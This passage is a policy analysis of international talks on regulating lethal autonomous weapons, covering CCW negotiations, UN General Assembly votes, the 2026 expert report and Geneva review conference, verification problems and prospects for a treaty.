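The CCW has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Members agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, and have argued ever since about whether to negotiate. In 2018 a clear majority wanted to start negotiations the following year. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed any work towards a treaty, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018). When a review conference in 2021 also failed to agree on negotiations, Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel in *Killer Robots* (2021).

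The talks have moved forward a little. The instructions that governments give their group of experts have become more specific, as campaigners' reports and a record of the 2023 decision by the United Nations (2025) show:

| Year | What the experts were to do |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Explore "options" for future work |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, in 10 days of meetings |
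| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Elaborate the instrument itself by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding |

Each country chooses which CCW protocols to accept, so an opponent could let others write a protocol and then decline to join it. Opponents that block the talks probably expect a protocol to affect them even if they don't join. It could, for example, make autonomous weapons harder to sell or make allies reluctant to host them. India told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that countries should avoid the "stigmatization" of new technologies.

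### Voluntary promises

Some governments that oppose a treaty have offered promises instead. In 2021 the United States proposed a code of conduct, which got little support. In February 2023 it presented a 12-point political declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The declaration calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop* quotes a campaigner who called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

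By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the American declaration. Campaigners feared that such promises would make autonomous weapons seem acceptable without limiting them. This criticism may be too harsh, because a promise to test weapons is still useful if a government keeps it.

The summits then lost support. China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul in 2024, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. The Spanish text tried to turn the principles of the first two summits into practical steps, so some governments may have found it too specific.

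The United States signed in 2024 although China stayed out, and changed its position only after Trump returned to office. This order of events doesn't really support the idea that Washington and Beijing each refused because the other did. Hegseth had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025, which sounds like a general dislike of legal limits. Russia had been open about its view for longer. In May 2023, one of its diplomats told a UN debate that many delegations prioritised human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

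### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but those on weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text a few weeks before the full Assembly does.

The committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed easily in 2023. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the next resolution in the Assembly. The 2024 tallies below are from the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the 2025 tallies are from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal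 autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Vision of Humanity reports that in November 2025 the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting against the resolution, while China abstained again. Russia and China had voted the same way in 2023, so the United States was not responding to a change in their votes. The new text was also stronger than the first resolution, which asked the secretary-general to collect opinions. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations". Together, a new US president and the stronger text probably explain the American switch better than anything a rival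 did.

In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Voting for such a call commits a government to much less than signing a treaty, so probably far fewer than 163 states would join one.

The Assembly also voted on two wider AI resolutions in December 2025, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records. One arranged informal talks in Geneva on military AI and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

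The other resolution demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems, and passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, although the first three had committed in 2022 to human control of nuclear decisions. All four may have objected to its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September

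The CCW's expert group had meanwhile worked on a draft during 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at the preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

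After years of failure, the group agreed how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's description, and the American delegation praised the final version as flexible and clear.

France's delegate explained that the report has two tiers. The first prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war. The second regulates the rest, which can be lawful in the right conditions. Their users must exercise control and judgment and take steps to reduce the risks.

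A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea would fall into the second tier. A drone that searches an area for infantry and attacks without human approval is harder to place. The Red Cross would ban even an accurate one, because it wants the first tier to include all autonomous weapons that directly target people, as well as those with unpredictable effects. An army could argue that the drone is lawful wherever only enemy soldiers are present, and the agreed report does not rule out that argument.

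Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut from a stronger draft after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas the draft covered all international law.

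The removal of "reliability" and "traceability" is odd for the United States, since the Pentagon adopted both as ethical principles for its own AI in 2020. American officials apparently accept these standards more readily as policy they can change than as part of an international text. But the cuts may do less damage than they first appear to. According to in den Bosch, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, and still includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life.

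### The Geneva conference, 16 to 21 November

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with this report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In a video message, he asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on binding rules.

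By September, 76 states had said they favoured moving to negotiations, and 70 of these were voting members of the CCW, a majority of its membership. Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. Ukraine was apparently one of them, as the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists it among the countries that backed a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine has stronger military reasons than almost any other country to want drones that attack without a radio link, so its position is evidence that facing a dangerous enemy does not always turn a government against rules. But it might have been willing to sign only a treaty that let it keep most of its drones.

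The main governments had set out their positions in September:

| Country | Position at the preparatory meeting |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions needed; the expert group should remain a place for discussion |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges between states |
| China | More rules within the CCW, and a next mandate that every member can accept |
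| India | More discussion, with time to compare how countries apply the agreed elements |
| Britain | A new mandate that builds on the report and keeps the consensus |
| France | Willing to negotiate, but ready to accept less |
| Austria | Negotiations now, because another round of discussion would settle nothing |

Neither the Russian nor the American statement mentioned a rival, or the danger that one might cheat. India came closest when it said that countries live in "different security realities". Governments may have had rivals in mind without naming them, because diplomats have good reason to avoid sounding afraid, but the public record contains only indirect evidence that rivalry blocked the treaty.

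China's position is the least clear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries calling for new law on autonomous weapons, but China wanted to ban only their use, so it could accept such a ban and go on developing them. Its September statement was short enough to fit either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) ("Red Cross regrets lack of consensus to negotiate binding agreement on autonomous weapons") names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles and does not mention China, which may not have needed to object because others already were.

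The talks ran through Friday night and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. The final dispute was over whether the mandate should say "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Members settled on "elaborate", which some reports give as "develop". ABC Color wrote that countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, but the mandate does not say "negotiate".

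The expert group now has two years to draw up an instrument. It will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and could propose a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She was disappointed that arguments over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how well countries follow the existing protocols. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

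Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts can now draft a complete instrument instead of a list of elements. Yet the mandate lets opponents influence the wording for two years and still refuse to make it binding. Supporters may give up strong provisions to win over Russia and the United States and still end up with another voluntary declaration. They could reduce that risk by asking for a decision on legal force early in the talks, though a single country could refuse that too.

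### Whether existing law is enough

Russia opposes a treaty on the grounds that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to autonomous weapons. Its delegation saw no convincing case for further restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States takes a milder position and wants to spell out how existing rules apply before adding new ones.

Russia is right that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Commanders keep these duties when software chooses the target.

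The Red Cross answers that an autonomous weapon can make the duties very hard to carry out, because whoever switches it on may not know what it will hit, or when and where. To judge whether an attack would do disproportionate harm, a commander needs to know roughly who will be near the target at the time. If a drone were allowed to search a town for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it found, the commander would have to approve in advance an attack beside a school that might be empty at seven in the morning and full at nine.

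A treaty could deal with this by limiting how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and what it may attack. The Red Cross wants to set "red lines that should never be crossed" rather than ban all autonomous weapons, its official Cordula Droege said in The News' *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

Russia wants each state to decide for itself what form human control should take. Austria warned that this would produce "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and existing policies suggest it is right. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate" and Britain's is "context-appropriate", and an officer could not work out from either how long a drone may search.

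The Red Cross has the better argument about law-abiding armies. Some weapons could reduce harm, as Russia claims, but its delegation gave no figures. A new treaty would do less to restrain an army that already ignores the law, because that army could ignore the treaty too.

### Inspecting software

Governments also want to know whether others are keeping their promises. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements inspectors use to check missile treaties. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

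Inspectors might visit a base and find 50 drones whose software requires an operator's approval before each attack. Within an hour of their leaving, the unit could install a version that doesn't require it. The drones would look the same, but the inspectors' report would be out of date. The inspectors could demand to see the code, but an army would be very unlikely to agree, since an enemy who knew how the software recognises a tank could learn to disguise one.

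Some rules would be easier to check than others. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's wreckage showed that it had no antenna and revealed its target list. If a treaty required a working radio link or banned certain kinds of target, investigators could sometimes prove a violation, but only after an attack, and encryption would hide the target list. Armies would resist a rule about radio links because they want autonomy mainly for when the enemy jams those links.

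Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early to agree on limits. They discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in September would be one example, and India wanted something similar. Countries could explain how they test a weapon, or what makes it break off an attack, without sharing its code. Such exchanges would not expose a country determined to cheat, but they might correct exaggerated fears about what a rival is doing.

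### Washington and Beijing

An exchange like this would matter most between the United States and China. Their presidents' 2024 pledge covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks on enforcing it.

Agreement on conventional weapons is harder to reach, because an autonomous drone, unlike a nuclear launch by software, mostly endangers people other than its users. A ban on use alone, which China has preferred in the past, would also be difficult to rely on, because the Chinese and American armies could still build the weapons and train with them. In a war over Taiwan, either could switch on the autonomous mode with one order, and the other would have little time to find out. An American planner who expected that would want the same weapons ready.

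Even so, the two governments have some common ground in Geneva. Both joined the consensus on the September report, which accepts that people must exercise control and judgment, and both want the work to continue inside the CCW. They could start by comparing how they apply that principle to a particular kind of weapon.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a ban could also seek a treaty outside the CCW, as campaigners and willing governments did to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties were strict because no country could veto the text, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one.

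The General Assembly is another possible forum for negotiations because it decides by vote. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty, and officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on the subject in May 2025. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them to another forum. South Korea, which wants all the major states involved, gave the same warning. Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", which is consistent with wanting to keep its veto over the talks.

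The precedents are less encouraging than campaigners suggest. Governments can count and destroy landmines, but an autonomous mode may be a piece of software on a drone that the army would keep anyway. Members have also left such treaties when they felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Moscow. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. These withdrawals are clear evidence that fear of a rival can lead countries to abandon safeguards they had accepted for years.

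A treaty that the major powers did not join could still restrict them indirectly. Senator Gallego reminded the Pentagon that American forces depend on foreign bases, and a host government that had signed a ban might refuse to let autonomous weapons in. Belgium, a NATO member, was one of the seven countries that proposed binding negotiations in Geneva.
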